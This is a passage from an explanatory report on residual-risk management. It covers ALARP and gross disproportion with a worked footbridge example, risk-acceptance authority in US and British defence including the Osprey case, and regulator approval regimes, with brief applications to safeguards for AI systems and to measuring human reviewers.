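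In the first, in San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced up three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance was too short for him to make sense of the road ahead but long enough to reset the timer for the next alert. In the second, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired and speeding, and was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the camera system classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

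Better monitoring would help, and the NTSB recommends it. But the NTSB found that neither crash came from unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities, so more training would not have addressed the problem. It considers designs that keep drivers engaged stronger safeguards than warnings against disengagement. One such design lets the driver share the steering, which makes the car hold its lane less precisely and so discourages the driver from relying on it completely. The NTSB also praised Ford for making the hands-free mode available only on designated roads, a limit that works even if drivers don't know the instructions.

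### Where AI safeguards sit in the order

The same order can apply to an AI system. Suppose a company wants a language model to handle customers' refunds, and the hazard is that the model pays out money it shouldn't. The company could eliminate the hazard by giving the model no access to payments (step 1). It could alter the design so that the model can refund only the card that made the purchase (step 2). It could use separate software to block any refund above $50 (step 3), or only to flag it to a member of staff (step 4). It could also adopt a policy telling customers not to trick the model (step 5).

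Many AI safeguards belong on that last step. A usage policy, like the limits on use in customer contracts, works on people who read it and are willing to obey it. It does little against someone who intends harm, though it gives the provider grounds to close the account. Detecting the misuse and blocking it are separate measures and should have separate entries in the log.

Under the medical distinction, a disclaimer such as "This system can make mistakes" would get no credit for reducing risk, because it discloses a residual risk without telling anyone what to do. "Look up every case in the court's database before you cite it" is an instruction, and it could get some credit if a developer showed that lawyers actually followed it.

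Model documentation is more useful than its place in the order suggests, because its readers include engineers. If a developer documents that a model is unreliable on drug doses, a hospital can reduce the risk by building hard limits it would not otherwise have known to build. The documentation doesn't reduce the risk unless someone acts on it.

Human review belongs on step 5, not with engineered safeguards, even when the software refuses to proceed until someone clicks "approve". The software guarantees the click, but whether anyone has read the output depends on a procedure. Reading a draft also differs from watching a road, because a reviewer can stop and think, and a doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks. The driving studies are therefore a reason to measure how well reviewers do, but they don't prove that reviewers fail.

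A reviewer's catch rate is worth measuring again whenever the model improves, because the reviewer may relax when errors become rarer. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 letters a day with an error in one of every 200, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Of the five errors a day, one gets through. A new version makes a tenth as many errors, or one every two days, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of them. One bad letter then goes out every four days. This is a fourfold improvement, but a team that assumed the catch rate was still 80% would have recorded it as tenfold.

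A company can test its reviewer by slipping known errors into the queue, at a realistic rate and on ordinary working days, and counting how many the reviewer catches. A company that relies on its reviewer without such a test is making an assumption similar to Boeing's about how pilots would respond in the 737 MAX.

Low-order measures are still justified when the harm is minor, or when a better safeguard is on its way and someone with the authority has accepted the higher risk until then. They can also be justified when the higher steps would remove the benefit itself. For example, a pump with no basic mode could not give a drug that the library doesn't list, and a model that refused every medical question would be safer but much less useful. Warnings and checks can always be added to stronger measures to deal with whatever gets past them. But if a hazard could kill, a log entry that lists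 only a policy, a disclaimer and a reviewer should normally stay open, with a note of which higher steps the team considered and why it ruled them out.

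## How is it recorded that a hazard's risk is low enough?

A team that rules out a stronger safeguard has to give a reason, and in Britain the law limits which reasons are good enough. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach, according to CASCAIDr's legal summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

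Lord Justice Asquith said an owner should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave a precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), quotes a passage in which the court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

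HSE favours safety by telling its inspectors to presume that a company will adopt a measure unless the company can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made the idea general. It requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as meaning the same as ALARP. (European medical device law has a different phrase, "as far as possible".)

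### A risk can be ALARP and still too high

ALARP concerns what more a company could do about a risk. HSE uses a separate term, tolerability, for the question of whether the risk is too high for anyone to run. The idea came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE did so in 1988, then extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

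The framework has three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. As a guideline, a worker's risk becomes unacceptable above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, and a member of the public's above 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million a year, a risk is broadly acceptable for either. HSE still uses this framework unchanged. Its more detailed ALARP guidelines for inspectors also date from 2001, and HSE (2025) announced that it was reviewing those guidelines.

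A risk can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a machine operator has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying at the machine each year, and a £200 guard would halve it. The risk is tolerable but not ALARP, so the company must fit the guard. Suppose instead that a diver's job carries a 1 in 200 chance of death each year, and every further precaution is either impossible or extremely expensive. Nothing more is reasonably practicable, but the risk is five times the guideline limit, so the job has to change or stop unless there is some exceptional reason to continue.

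### Three ways to support the claim

Most ALARP claims rest on accepted good practice, not calculation. HSE defines good practice as standards that it has judged to satisfy the law when applied appropriately to a relevant case. It reaches that judgement through discussion with employers, trade unions, professional bodies and others. A company that follows such a standard mostly has to show that the standard fits its situation and that staff have applied it properly. A company that prefers another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

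Good practice is less demanding than best practice. HSE warns inspectors not to enforce a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. It also accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though a partial upgrade may be.

Good practice does not always cover a hazard fully, for example when the technology is new. The company then follows what good practice there is and considers what else it could do. Judgement is often enough to decide which further measures to take. It is clear that a company must make a cheap, simple change that removes much of the risk but can leave out a very expensive one that removes almost none.

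For the cases in between, a company can use cost-benefit analysis, which converts both the sacrifice and the reduction in risk into money. HSE doesn't let a company use the result as its sole argument for an ALARP decision, or to undermine existing standards and good practice. As in British defence projects, a tight budget is not an excuse. The nuclear regulator, ONR, ignores whether a company can afford a measure and holds companies of every size to the same standard.

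### The £2 million footbridge

Suppose 200 people work at a distribution depot where lorries and pedestrians share a yard. The fenced walkways and marked crossing meet accepted good practice, but there is still a 1 in 50 chance each year that a lorry will kill someone. Half of that risk is at the crossing. A footbridge would cost £2 million, last 20 years and reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 100.

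Tolerability is checked before costs and benefits are compared. If the 200 workers share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is within the guideline limit for workers. If one person bore all of it, the risk would be 20 times the limit without the bridge and 10 times the limit with it, and no cost-benefit calculation could justify carrying on.

Once the risk is shared out, the company can calculate that the bridge prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year (1/50 − 1/100), or 0.2 over 20 years. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the average cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is a value for the lost life itself, and the rest is financial, such as lost output.

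Benefit: 0.2 × £2,264,000 = £452,800

Cost ÷ benefit: £2,000,000 ÷ £452,800 ≈ 4.4

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would reject the bridge because it costs more than four times its benefit. Under ALARP, the company can reject it only if the cost is grossly more than the benefit. The ratio above which the cost counts as grossly more is called the disproportion factor. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, states that a measure is not worth doing if cost divided by benefit is greater than this factor. With a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to £1,358,400, so it could refuse the bridge. With a factor of 10, the limit would rise to £4,528,000, and it would have to build.

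No statute or court has fixed this number. HSE has no formula for it and wants a judgement in each case, with a higher factor for higher risks. The draft checklist indicates only that factors run upwards from 1. HSE does report rules of thumb from its nuclear directorate, which go back to its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. These are factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. On those figures, the depot could decline to build a bridge for its own workers but might have to build one for the public if their risk were high.

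HSE also wants companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the result changes, especially when they are using the calculation to justify rejecting a safety measure.

| Change to the assumptions | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £452,800 | 4.4 | Refuse | Build |
| The chance of a death is twice as high, with and without the bridge | £905,600 | 2.2 | Build | Build |
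| Later benefits count for less, at HSE's rate of 1.5% a year | £389,000 | 5.1 | Refuse | Build |
| The depot closes after 5 years | £113,200 | 17.7 | Refuse | Refuse |

The row with the doubled risk is the most troubling, because the depot could not rule that risk out from its own history. A site with a 1 in 50 chance of a death each year has an 82% chance of having no deaths in ten years. At 1 in 25, the chance is still 66%.

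### Does the cost have to be "grossly" too high?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the gross disproportion test give different answers whenever the ratio of cost to benefit falls between 1 and the disproportion factor. *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, an academic paper, tries to resolve this apparent conflict. The economic objection to the test is that the bridge costs £10 million for each death it prevents, and the same money might prevent more deaths elsewhere. An argument for the test is that the company saves the money while people in the yard bear the risk of death. The company also supplies most of the estimates, so a margin gives some protection if they are optimistic.

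English case law conflicts as well. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review, took up the point in November 2025, complaining that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet" that forces risks ever lower even when the benefit is negligible. It recommended asking instead what is proportionate, using a test that was the same in substance as one Nail's law firm had submitted.

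Under the change described in 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a company would weigh the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of a safety measure, whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, and relevant policy guidance. The barristers expect the change to affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government made a narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers. It intended to finalise any changes by the end of 2026. The reply also reverses the existing test, saying that the benefit must not be grossly disproportionate to the cost, which is some evidence that a definition would help. Meanwhile, anyone recording an ALARP decision would do well to write down which test and factor they used, because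 either could easily change the decision on the footbridge, where the ratio is 4.4.

### A weak entry and a strong one

Before refusing the bridge, the depot should look for a cheaper measure. Most people cross the yard at shift changes. Suppose that making lorries wait at the gate during those minutes would remove three-quarters of the risk at the crossing, cutting the yearly chance of a death in the yard from 1 in 50 to 1 in 80. Making them wait costs £15,000 a year, or £300,000 over 20 years. Over that period it prevents 0.15 expected deaths, a benefit valued at £339,600. The benefit exceeds the cost, so the depot has to make the lorries wait.

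The bridge now looks much worse because it would remove only the last quarter of the crossing risk. It would prevent 0.05 expected deaths for the same £2 million, which raises its ratio from 4.4 to 17.7. Here are two ways to record the result.

| Part of the entry | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and accident | Vehicles in yard | People on foot cross the path of moving lorries; a lorry hits someone |
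| People at risk | Staff | 200 workers, of whom three yard marshals are the most exposed |
| Mitigations and evidence | Crossing, signs, training | Walkways and crossing: inspection report, 2 March 2026. Gate rule: records show 2 breaches in 84 shift changes |
| Good practice | Compliant | Title and edition of the guidance, with a check against each point |
| Remaining risk | Low | 1 in 80 a year that someone dies. Per person: 1 in 16,000 on average, about 1 in 2,000 for a marshal |
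| Mitigations rejected | Footbridge too expensive | Footbridge: £2 million to prevent 0.05 expected deaths; ratio 17.7 against a factor of 3. Automatic braking: outside hauliers own the lorries, so negotiate when contracts renew in June 2027 |
| Assumptions and uncertainty | (blank) | Depot stays open 20 years; drivers keep to the gate rule. Chance of a death could be half or double the estimate; if double, marshals reach the 1 in 1,000 limit |
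| Decision | Risk is ALARP | Tolerable, and ALARP under the gross disproportion test, 9 March 2026; name of the person accepting the risk |
| Owner | Operations | Gate rule: the yard manager, by name. Walkways: the facilities manager, by name |
| Review | As required | June 2027, or after any collision, near miss, change in traffic or rise in gate breaches |

Nobody could check the weak entry, even if every line of it is true. A reader who doubts the strong entry can redo the sum with different numbers, or go and watch the gate. The average of 1 in 16,000 would have hidden the marshals' risk, which is eight times higher and might be at the limit. The line about marshals should prompt someone to measure, well before June 2027, how long they spend near moving lorries.

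The gate records matter because the ratio is 17.7 only while lorries wait. If drivers stop waiting, it falls back towards 4.4. Without these records, a manager could introduce a cheap, flimsy measure, credit it with most of the benefit and use it to make a robust measure look wasteful.

Companies have had trouble keeping such records. In 2025, Britain's rail regulator found that the industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently. It recommended that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, better document its decisions on major safety measures and reconsider them when costs or benefits change significantly. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), by two of the regulator's directors, describes how Network Rail applied a new cost-benefit tool to recommendations from accident investigators.

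After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, Network Rail accepted recommendations on managing vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. A measure whose benefit exceeds its cost passes whatever disproportion factor is used. After a collision between trains near Salisbury, Network Rail decided that altering existing train protection equipment was not reasonably practicable and would not address the risk from poor grip on the rails. A later reader would want the cost-benefit ratio and the disproportion factor for this refusal more than for the accepted measures, but the letter includes neither.

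### Working backwards from the answer

People often do these sums when they already know which answer they want. A manager who doesn't want a footbridge can assume that the depot will close in five years, and the ratio then exceeds even a disproportion factor of 10. One check is to compare the assumption with the company's other plans. If the company justifies a new warehouse roof by assuming 20 more years of use, it can't assume five in the hazard log. It also helps to choose the disproportion factor before anyone works out the ratio.

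Some of the inputs are value judgements that look like data, and recording them lets other people dispute them. The figure of £2,264,000 is an average for appraising policy, and HSE warns that it is considerably uncertain. The 1.5% discount rate depends on a view about how much a future death should count today. Using a factor of 10 for the public and 3 for workers may reflect the idea that workers have agreed to some risk, which is more convincing for workers who could easily find another job. HSE treats the result of the calculation as one of several considerations, and for high hazards it may also take account of how the public feels about the risk.

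Even a well-argued entry is only the company's claim that the risk is low enough. An inspector can accept or challenge it, but only a court can settle whether the company did everything reasonably practicable, and in a prosecution the company has to prove that it did. Thirty years without a death would not be enough proof, because the duty covers any reasonably foreseeable harm, even if it has never happened. HSE's prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

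Such penalties give companies a reason to keep honest records, but may also make them too cautious. The Taskforce found that nuclear companies can be reluctant to defend an ALARP decision even when the regulator's challenge is clearly over-conservative. Spending £2 million on an unnecessary measure is also an error, but it is unlikely to lead to prosecution.

### What is missing for AI

Existing law requires British employers to manage workplace risks from AI, as the board minutes of HSE (2026) confirm. If the depot put an AI system in charge of its lorries, it would need an ALARP argument for that as well. But it would have less guidance on good practice to rely on, because HSE is still working with standards bodies to establish benchmarks for AI that interacts with machinery.

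Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, so nearly all existing practice is theirs. By HSE's reasoning, their practice doesn't count as good practice until someone has evaluated it. An outside body would need to judge which of the developers' safeguards are adequate, since otherwise the developers would be setting their own standard.

Cost-benefit analysis is even less help when people dispute the probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and would halve the one-year chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the ratio of cost to benefit is 1.8, and the developer should adopt the safeguard under any of HSE's rules of thumb. If the chance is 1 in a million, the ratio is about 1,800, and the developer could refuse under all of them. Informed people disagree about catastrophic risks from AI by at least this much,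 and a disproportion factor between 2 and 10 is far too small to allow for that disagreement.

Developers can still use qualitative judgement, which can settle more decisions than one might expect. In the earlier example of a model that handles refunds, separate software that blocks large payments costs little and plainly reduces losses, so the developer can decide on it without estimating a probability. The ALARP presumption also helps when estimates conflict, because a developer that wants to leave out a safeguard must justify that choice.

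A developer could also complete most of the strong entry without an agreed probability. It could record which safeguards it rejected and why, whose estimates it relied on, how far other estimates differed, and what evidence would change its mind. The review date should be soon, because costs and capabilities change quickly. A developer might reject a monitoring tool in March because it doubles the cost of running the model, then find by September that a cheaper version adds only 5% to that cost.

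## Who may accept residual risk at each level?

Once a hazard's log entry is complete, someone with the authority to accept the residual risk must still decide whether to do so. In defence, who has that authority usually depends on the size of the risk. A project's own manager can accept a small risk, but a larger one has to go to someone more senior.

### The American ladder

American programmes place each hazard on the grid that gave the invented pump its ratings.

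| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets out who may accept risk at each level. The programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of a service such as the Navy, or to the defence acquisition executive, who has that role for the whole department. If several services share a programme, the officials who accept its risks come from the lead service.

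The 2012 grid is still in use. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), a supplement to the US Air Force's safety rules, cites the standard that contains the grid. A working group had found 62 gaps in that standard by 2024, according to slides from NDIA (2024), a defence industry association.

Serious and high risks also need the formal concurrence of a user representative, who comes from the command responsible for the people exposed. The Department of Defense standard requires this person to be a peer of the acceptance authority, which makes it easier for them to disagree. In slides on the policy, the consultant Karen Gill (2012) describes concurrence as a recommendation and notes that the authority can still decline the risk. It is less clear whether the authority may accept a risk the user representative has refused. The instruction makes concurrence a precondition,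 which suggests it may not, but an authority can normally overrule a recommendation.

According to Gill, a risk acceptance applies only to a specific configuration, way of operating and environment, so a change in any of these requires a new acceptance before anyone is exposed to the risk. For example, permission to fly a prototype over an empty range by day would not cover carrying troops in it at night.

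### Three ranks of British duty holder

In British military aviation, named individuals own the risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's RA 1210, *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)*, gives "duty holders" a personal duty of care towards everyone their flying affects. Duty holders are ranked as senior, operating or delivery. The ministry's matrix rates each risk from low to very high, and the rating determines which rank owns it.

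| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Very high: senior | Very high: senior | High: operating | Medium: operating |
| Occasional | Very high: senior | High: operating | Medium: operating | Low: delivery |
| Remote | High: operating | Medium: operating | Low: delivery | Low: delivery |
| Improbable | Medium: operating | Low: delivery | Low: delivery | Low: delivery |

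The British and American grids define the same words differently. One possible death is enough for "catastrophic" on the American grid, but the British grid requires three among the ministry's people involved in the activity, or one among the public. The British grid also measures likelihood in calendar years, with "remote" meaning one or more times in ten years. If a fleet starts flying twice as much, its hazards can therefore move up the likelihood scale without any change to the aircraft.

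The ministry kept the matrix small because the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, recommended a grid no larger than four by four. A risk's position in the matrix determines only who owns the risk. The owner must separately show that the risk is ALARP and tolerable.

Duty holders can ask someone else to manage a risk, but they remain accountable for it. They refer a risk upwards when it exceeds what they may accept, and the superior must report back formally on what was done. If an accident could provoke a political response, for instance because it would kill many people at once, the risk belongs to a senior duty holder whatever its rating. The Secretary of State must be told before the senior duty holder accepts the risk, though the rule does not require the minister's signature.

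A new duty holder has to review every existing risk to life and be personally content that each is ALARP and tolerable. The system safety rules in the American instruction do not require this, so an American official can inherit a predecessor's acceptances without looking at them.

For contractors who fly military aircraft, the British rule makes one accountable manager the owner of every risk, instead of assigning risks to different ranks by level. This makes it obvious whom to blame, but nobody more senior in the company has to look at the largest risks.

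### How a new rating changes the signature

Suppose engineers expect a shaft in an American helicopter to break and kill the crew 1.6 times per million flight hours. The American standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, which this programme counts per flight hour. The failure is therefore "remote" and the risk is serious. The programme executive officer must sign, the user representative must concur, and programme reviews must cover the risk.

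An engineer then points out that mechanics inspect the shafts, and estimates that they will find half of the cracks in time. This lowers the expected rate to 0.8 per million, the probability to "improbable" and the risk to medium. The manager can now accept the risk without the officer's signature or the user's formal concurrence.

The engineer may well be right, but a manager with a delivery date has a strong reason to agree and little reason to ask how often mechanics miss cracks. The temptation to agree is greatest near a boundary between risk levels. Cutting the rate from 16 per million to 1.6 would make the shaft ten times safer without changing who signs, while the much smaller cut from 1.6 to 0.8 would change who signs.

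Several rules in the American standard make this harder to abuse. A programme can't change the tables without formal approval. It must document any numbers it uses to define probability levels and log its evidence that each mitigation works, which here might be a test of how many known cracks the mechanics found. The initial risk stays in the log, so later readers can see how far the rating dropped. The user representative takes part throughout and can object to a rating even for medium risks, which need no formal concurrence. For Air Force programmes, an Aerospace Corporation checklist also calls for risk assessments to go through safety offices at the centre or the major command.

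These checks still let a manager accept the lower rating that gives the manager authority over the risk. This can happen when service data show that a risk is lower than people thought, because the standard then requires acceptance at the revised level. One remedy would be to require the official who held the risk at the higher level to agree to release it.

Service records are rarely long enough to support a rating of "improbable". The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, has flown over 840,000 hours (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026, *V-22 Program Update*). Even if a particular hazard had never caused an accident, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 3.6 per million hours, which is still too high for "improbable". The rating therefore has to rest largely on engineering analysis, and the office that wants the lower rating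 may also commission that analysis.

Assessors sometimes leave a risk rating unchanged. The Osprey's gears can crack because of impurities in their steel, and The Air Current (2025), an aviation trade publication, reviewed a December 2024 assessment of a cleaner steel. The assessors estimated that it would cut the risk of these failures by 85%, but concluded that catastrophic failures would still not fall below one per million flight hours, so the risk would remain "serious" for the foreseeable future. Together, these figures imply a rate of at least 6.7 per million flight hours before the change.

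On the British matrix, the operating duty holder owns catastrophic risks rated either "remote" or "improbable", so re-rating one from "remote" to "improbable" doesn't change its owner. The incentive to re-rate appears one row higher, where a move from "occasional" to "remote" transfers the risk from the senior duty holder to the operating duty holder. Any scheme with ranks will have such a boundary somewhere, but the British scheme never gives a catastrophic risk to the lowest rank.

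### Seniority and independence

In the American system, an escalated risk goes to a more senior official, but Gill notes that the authority to accept it stays within the acquisition chain, the part of the department that buys equipment. The senior official also has budgets and delivery dates to worry about.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, found that NASA's shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety work, and even decided how much safety oversight it needed. Each launch required a certificate of flight readiness, which was supposed to involve an independent check. In practice, safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

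After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency, led by an associate administrator who reported to the head of NASA. NASA created the office within months, but its leader did not get direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes and centres for money.

The Board contrasted this with two US Navy programmes that separate technical and funding authority from programme management on safety matters. SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, protects submarines against flooding. Naval Reactors is responsible for their nuclear propulsion.

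A submarine programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from two other organisations, the one with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. At Naval Reactors, the technical authority is responsible for safety, rather than a safety office that only observes from outside. The Board thought it crucial to separate technical authority from programme management because managers have to consider cost and schedule, while the people responsible for the requirements tend to care more about safety and technical rigour.

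The nuclear navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also studied the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, and the Board credited the independent checks for the lower rate.

But the Board chose these organisations because they had done well. The submarine programmes also had extensive training, stable requirements and some protection from budget cuts, any of which could explain part of their record. The two groups of launches may have differed in more than who checked them. A separate technical authority may also refuse too readily, since it doesn't suffer from delays. The comparison gives good reason to separate the roles, but it doesn't show how many accidents that prevents.

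In 2002, a task force proposed a less drastic arrangement, in which NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body would each hold a "key" to a shuttle launch. The Board agreed that an independent body needed the power to stop a launch, though it did not consider this a perfect solution.

### What senior authority did for the Osprey

It is hard to test whether rank improves these decisions, because nobody gives the same risk to a manager and a general and compares the results. There is, however, a detailed record of what happened to the Osprey's risks above the programme manager's level.

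Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. In December 2025 the Navy published a review that, according to The Air Current, listed 12 unresolved risks rated catastrophic and "remote", more than for any other aircraft in its fleet. All 12 were serious, so only someone at the programme executive officer's level or above could accept them. Six of them had already materialised in 74 in-flight events, three with catastrophic outcomes. Associated Press' *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) reports that the Osprey's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft.

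One of the 12 was a clutch fault that can wreck the transmission. The programme first saw it in 2010 and classed it as serious. Engineers redesigned the clutch and updated procedures without fully understanding the fault. In June 2022, the fault brought down an Osprey and killed five Marines. The programme had no effective mitigation against the worst outcome until 2023.

The gear defect dated back to 2006, but Associated Press reports that the programme office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024. By then a gear failure had killed eight people off Japan. The Air Current, however, reports that risk assessments showed the Navy's aviation command had known of the danger for over a decade. Both accounts can be true if the earlier assessments never led to a formal decision. The Osprey fleet also returned to flight in March 2024, after being grounded for about three months,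 so the acceptance seems to have come when someone needed permission to fly again.

The system of acceptance levels failed for the Osprey's gears because nobody obtained a formal decision for years. The clutch risk was rated high enough to need senior attention from the start, but an effective mitigation still took 13 years. That doesn't show that programme managers would have done better, because lower-level risks lingered too. The Osprey had another 16 unresolved catastrophic risks rated "improbable", which a manager could accept.

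The record is also skewed, because investigators study aircraft that crash. When a senior official refuses to sign and forces a repair, there may be no accident and no public report. Dougherty and Walsh, the admiral and general responsible for the aircraft, say the programme eliminated 29 system safety risks and downgraded five over 20 years. Pressure from senior officials may have contributed to some of those changes.

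Senior leaders paid more attention after the crashes. From 2024, action plans named an owner, a completion date and a source of funding. The Navy has also directed programme executive officers to review all their programmes' risks every year. By February 2026, it had closed 24 of the 32 recommendations from its review. Hardware fixes are taking longer. Associated Press reports that the military will not fully deal with the gear problem until 2033 or the clutch problem until 2034.

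### What an acceptance authority needs

The Osprey and submarine cases suggest that a signatory needs other qualifications besides rank. The most basic is knowledge of the risk, which becomes harder to get as the decision moves further from the engineers. Naval Reactors requires formal written reports with independent peer review, and requires that minority opinions be heard. If nobody dissents, its managers have to do the critical examination themselves.

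Users need the same knowledge before they concur, because a commander who doesn't know about a gear defect can't meaningfully agree to fly with it. The Air Current reports that the investigation of the crash off Japan found that safety assessments had received "insufficient treatment at the program level" and that the services had not been told enough about them.

A signatory also needs the power to pay for a repair or stop the activity. Someone who can do neither has little choice but to accept the risk. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Osprey risks stayed open so long partly because the officials who controlled the services' money did not consistently agree to fund repairs. Moldafsky (2026) presented the GAO's findings to Congress in *Osprey Aircraft*.

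The programme office also treated staffing and training as out of scope because the services were responsible for them, although Osprey units had raised them as top safety issues. An official could therefore accept the risk from a gearbox without any say over the staffing and training of the overstretched mechanics who maintained it.

Stopping operations is often harder than accepting a risk. When a new risk appears in service, the alternative to accepting it may be to ground the fleet, which Gill says is generally unacceptable to the people who need the aircraft. Gill recommends a time limit for funding and installing a repair. If the 2010 acceptance of the clutch risk had carried a two-year limit, someone would have had to justify it again in 2012.

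The signatory should also expect to answer for the decision later. British duty holders answer personally to the Secretary of State through their superiors. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, so is likely to still be in the job when the consequences appear. The median age of 28 unresolved Osprey risks was about nine years. If officials changed jobs every three years, a risk of that age would have passed through three of them. GAO found that nobody was responsible for periodically reviewing progress on these risks, and its *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) still listed the recommendation to fix this as open in July 2026.

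These requirements are hard to combine with independence from the budget and schedule. The person who can pay for a repair usually has other uses for the money, and the person who can stop the flying usually wants the mission to go ahead. The submarine programmes deal with this by giving the technical authority its own power over funding. The British rule leaves the decision with the commanders who run the flying, but makes them personally accountable and requires that the head of the Defence Safety Authority be told when a risk goes to the top rank.

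Joan Pike, the medical director in the pump example, has the medical knowledge and signs in her own name. But if the sales director sets the launch date and she can only advise against it, she can't stop the launch. She also isn't independent enough if her bonus depends on it. The company could give her a veto and stop tying her bonus to the launch, or it could require a second signature from an engineer outside the project. Neither option requires anyone more senior than Pike.

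## Must a regulator approve residual risk?

Giving Joan Pike a veto, or adding a second signature, would still leave the decision inside the company that wants to sell the pump. Many industries also have an outside regulator, whose power varies widely. Britain's nuclear regulator can stop a reactor from starting up, while the American car regulator does not approve new models.

### Four arrangements

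The nuclear arrangement is the strictest. A British nuclear site needs a licence with 36 standard conditions, which give ONR six legal powers over the company. ONR can set a "hold point", a stage that work may not pass without its formal consent. The company supports its request for consent with a safety case. The licence alone permits little. Sizewell C received its licence in May 2024, but this did not allow nuclear-related construction to start, according to BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*.

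Offshore, HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the regulator. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an installation's safety case is "current" only once they have accepted it, though some later revisions can take effect without acceptance. The rules are looser for onshore chemical sites. The operator must demonstrate to the regulator that it has taken all necessary measures. The regulator examines the operator's report and can shut the site down, but does not formally accept the report.

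In Europe, a railway planning a significant change decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, but an independent body reviews its work first. The railway can show that a hazard is under control by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk. The independent body reports on this work, and the railway may disagree with the report if it documents why. The railway then signs a declaration that the risks are acceptable. New trains also need authorisation from a public authority.

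American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it buys some models to test against those standards, investigates complaints and can order recalls. Where no standard covers a feature, such as how Autopilot supervised drivers, the maker alone decides whether the residual risk is acceptable until someone finds a defect.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Who answers after an accident |
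|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | The licensee, but ONR must consent at hold points | The licensee's safety case and ONR's assessment of it | The licensee, which is liable for injuries to the public even if it was not at fault |
| British offshore installations | The operator or owner, but the regulator must accept the safety case | The safety case, and checks by independent specialists | The operator or owner |
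| European rail changes | The railway or supplier proposing the change | The hazard record and the independent body's report | The railway or supplier |
| US cars | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's own tests and analysis | The manufacturer, through recalls and lawsuits |

### Approval leaves the risk with the company

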